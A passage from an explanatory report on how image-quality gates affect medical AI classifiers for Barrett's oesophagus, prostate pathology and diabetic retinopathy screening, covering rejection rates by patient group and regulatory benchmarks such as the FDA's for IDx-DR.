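Without the filter, the detector would have raised an alarm on 786 of the 956 frames. With it, the detector raises an alarm on 462 (48%). Whether this helps the patient depends on how the endoscopist responds to the warning. Rinsing the lining, adding air and looking again gives the detector a better view of the same lesion, but if the endoscopist ignores the warning, 324 correct alarms are lost.

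Jong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but report that only two patients lost all their frames, so the detector would still have had a chance to find most of the lesions. However, they tested the system on recordings, so they couldn't observe how endoscopists would respond to the warnings.

### Whether gates reject the right images

Developers usually train a gate on human judgments of quality. The images that people dislike are not necessarily the ones that mislead a network.

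The Barrett's filter did better than chance at removing the frames with neoplasia that the detector missed. It removed 69% of them, compared with 41% of those that the detector caught. But the detector was still right on 73% of the frames with neoplasia that the filter removed, so human standards of quality were a fairly weak guide to the detector's errors.

The detector's errors also depended on the type of fault. Its sensitivity was 68% on frames with poor clarity and 64% where the oesophagus had collapsed. Dirty frames mainly caused false alarms, and specificity fell to 61%. Jong and colleagues suggest that blurred and dark frames contain too little information, while mucus and bubbles add detail that looks like disease. A gate with a separate score for each fault could therefore reject more blurred frames where missed cancers matter most, and accept more frames with mucus where a false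 alarm does little harm.

A quality gate can also accept images that look fine to people but that the network misclassifies. In the prostate test, the network missed 5% of tumour patches at a level of blur that pathologists still found tolerable. A gate trained on the pathologists' judgements would presumably have accepted those patches.

Retinal programs and human graders often differ in which images they reject for poor quality. ARDA rejected more images than the graders did. The Danish and Punjabi programs rejected almost none, although both were able to reject images. In a small Norwegian study, *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading*, EyeArt and the human graders both rejected some images, but each also rejected a few that the other accepted.

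In the Danish study, Krogh and colleagues report that the program's sensitivity was 73.7% on all images and 80.0% after they removed those that experts considered ungradable. This difference is weak evidence on its own because it comes from only four diseased eyes, two of which the program missed. The program's results on the removed images are more informative. It flagged 4 of the 62 (6%) as diseased, compared with 41 of the 274 better images (15%).

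On the removed images, the program agreed with the specialists' diagnosis in 58 of 62 cases (94%), compared with 88% on the good images. This higher agreement is not evidence of robustness, because the program classifies an eye as healthy if blur hides the red spots it relies on, and most of these patients were healthy. Average accuracy can therefore make a quality gate seem unnecessary even when the images give the program little usable information.

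To judge a gate that rejects low-quality scans, developers need to know what share of the classifier's errors it removes and what share of its correct answers it removes. They need to count missed disease and false alarms separately. They could also train the gate on the classifier's errors, or let the classifier decline cases when it is uncertain, though blur can cause confident errors.

### Which patients have poor images

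Poor image quality affects some groups much more than others. ARDA rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger people. Brant and colleagues suggest that cataracts and pupils that did not open fully may explain this, but they had no photographs of the front of the eye to check. The proportion of ungradable images was also slightly higher for men (22.2%) than for women (19.5%).

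An average can hide the effect on older patients. If ARDA found 95% of the disease on readable photographs in both age groups, and disease were equally common in readable and rejected photographs, the program itself would detect 81% of cases among younger people but only 64% among those over 60. A report of 95% sensitivity in each group would look fair, even though older patients would depend far more on second visits, which may be harder for them to make.

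Cataract can cause a different problem if the quality check accepts too many images. In Punjab, human graders rejected 50 eyes, 21 of which had a cataract. The program rejected only four eyes, none with a cataract, so it issued a result for all 21. A rejection might have led to an examination that found the cataract and any retinopathy behind it, whereas a "no retinopathy" result could leave both untreated.

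(Duggal and colleagues report that the Punjab program had a sensitivity of 99.6% for any retinopathy, but this can't be right. It flagged 124 eyes and the graders found 189 with disease, so its sensitivity was at most 66%. The paper appears to have swapped sensitivity and specificity, which it gives as 64.7%.)

Image quality also varies between sites. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports that, in research at Temple University in Philadelphia, photographs from nine primary care clinics were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. Autonomous screening should help most in primary care, because many patients there do not see an eye specialist. Tests in eye hospitals may therefore underestimate how often images are unusable in the places that need the software.

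Differences between patient groups can be small. Retinal Physician describes a test of eight programs on 201,438 screening visits in north-east London. Each program's results typically varied by less than 2% across age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation. The English service uses drops to widen the pupil and has trained graders, so this result may not apply to a clinic that has neither.

### Regulatory benchmarks

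IDx-DR was the first retinal program that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared to work autonomously. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that "autonomous" means the program reads the images without a doctor reviewing them at the point of care. If the program accepts a poor photograph, a doctor won't catch the error at that stage.

According to Duggal and colleagues, the FDA's benchmark for the main IDx-DR trial was a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%. The program reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity in that trial of 900 patients, and the FDA cleared it in 2018. Such a benchmark does not by itself limit how many patients a program may leave without a result. In the German study, IDx-DR would have met the benchmark on the patients it could grade, with 90.2% sensitivity and 83.0% specificity. If everyone else had been referred, it would still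 have met the sensitivity requirement, but its specificity would have been 57%, far below the required level.

In Europe, a product needs a CE mark, which is a declaration that it meets the EU's requirements. All eight programs in the London test had one, but they wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of the visits by patients with no retinopathy, so a buyer could not tell from the mark how many healthy people a program would send for further checks. Their sensitivity for disease that needs referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, while the English programme requires more than 85% from its human graders.

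Brant and colleagues recommend that makers publish performance data after release, because cameras, patients and software all change. They believe their study of ARDA, published six years after ARDA received its CE mark, was the first large report of this kind for any approved eye-disease program. The study's main accuracy figures cover only gradable photographs on which all three graders agreed, but it also reports the rejection rate, overall and by age and sex, so a clinic can estimate how many of its patients would need a second visit.
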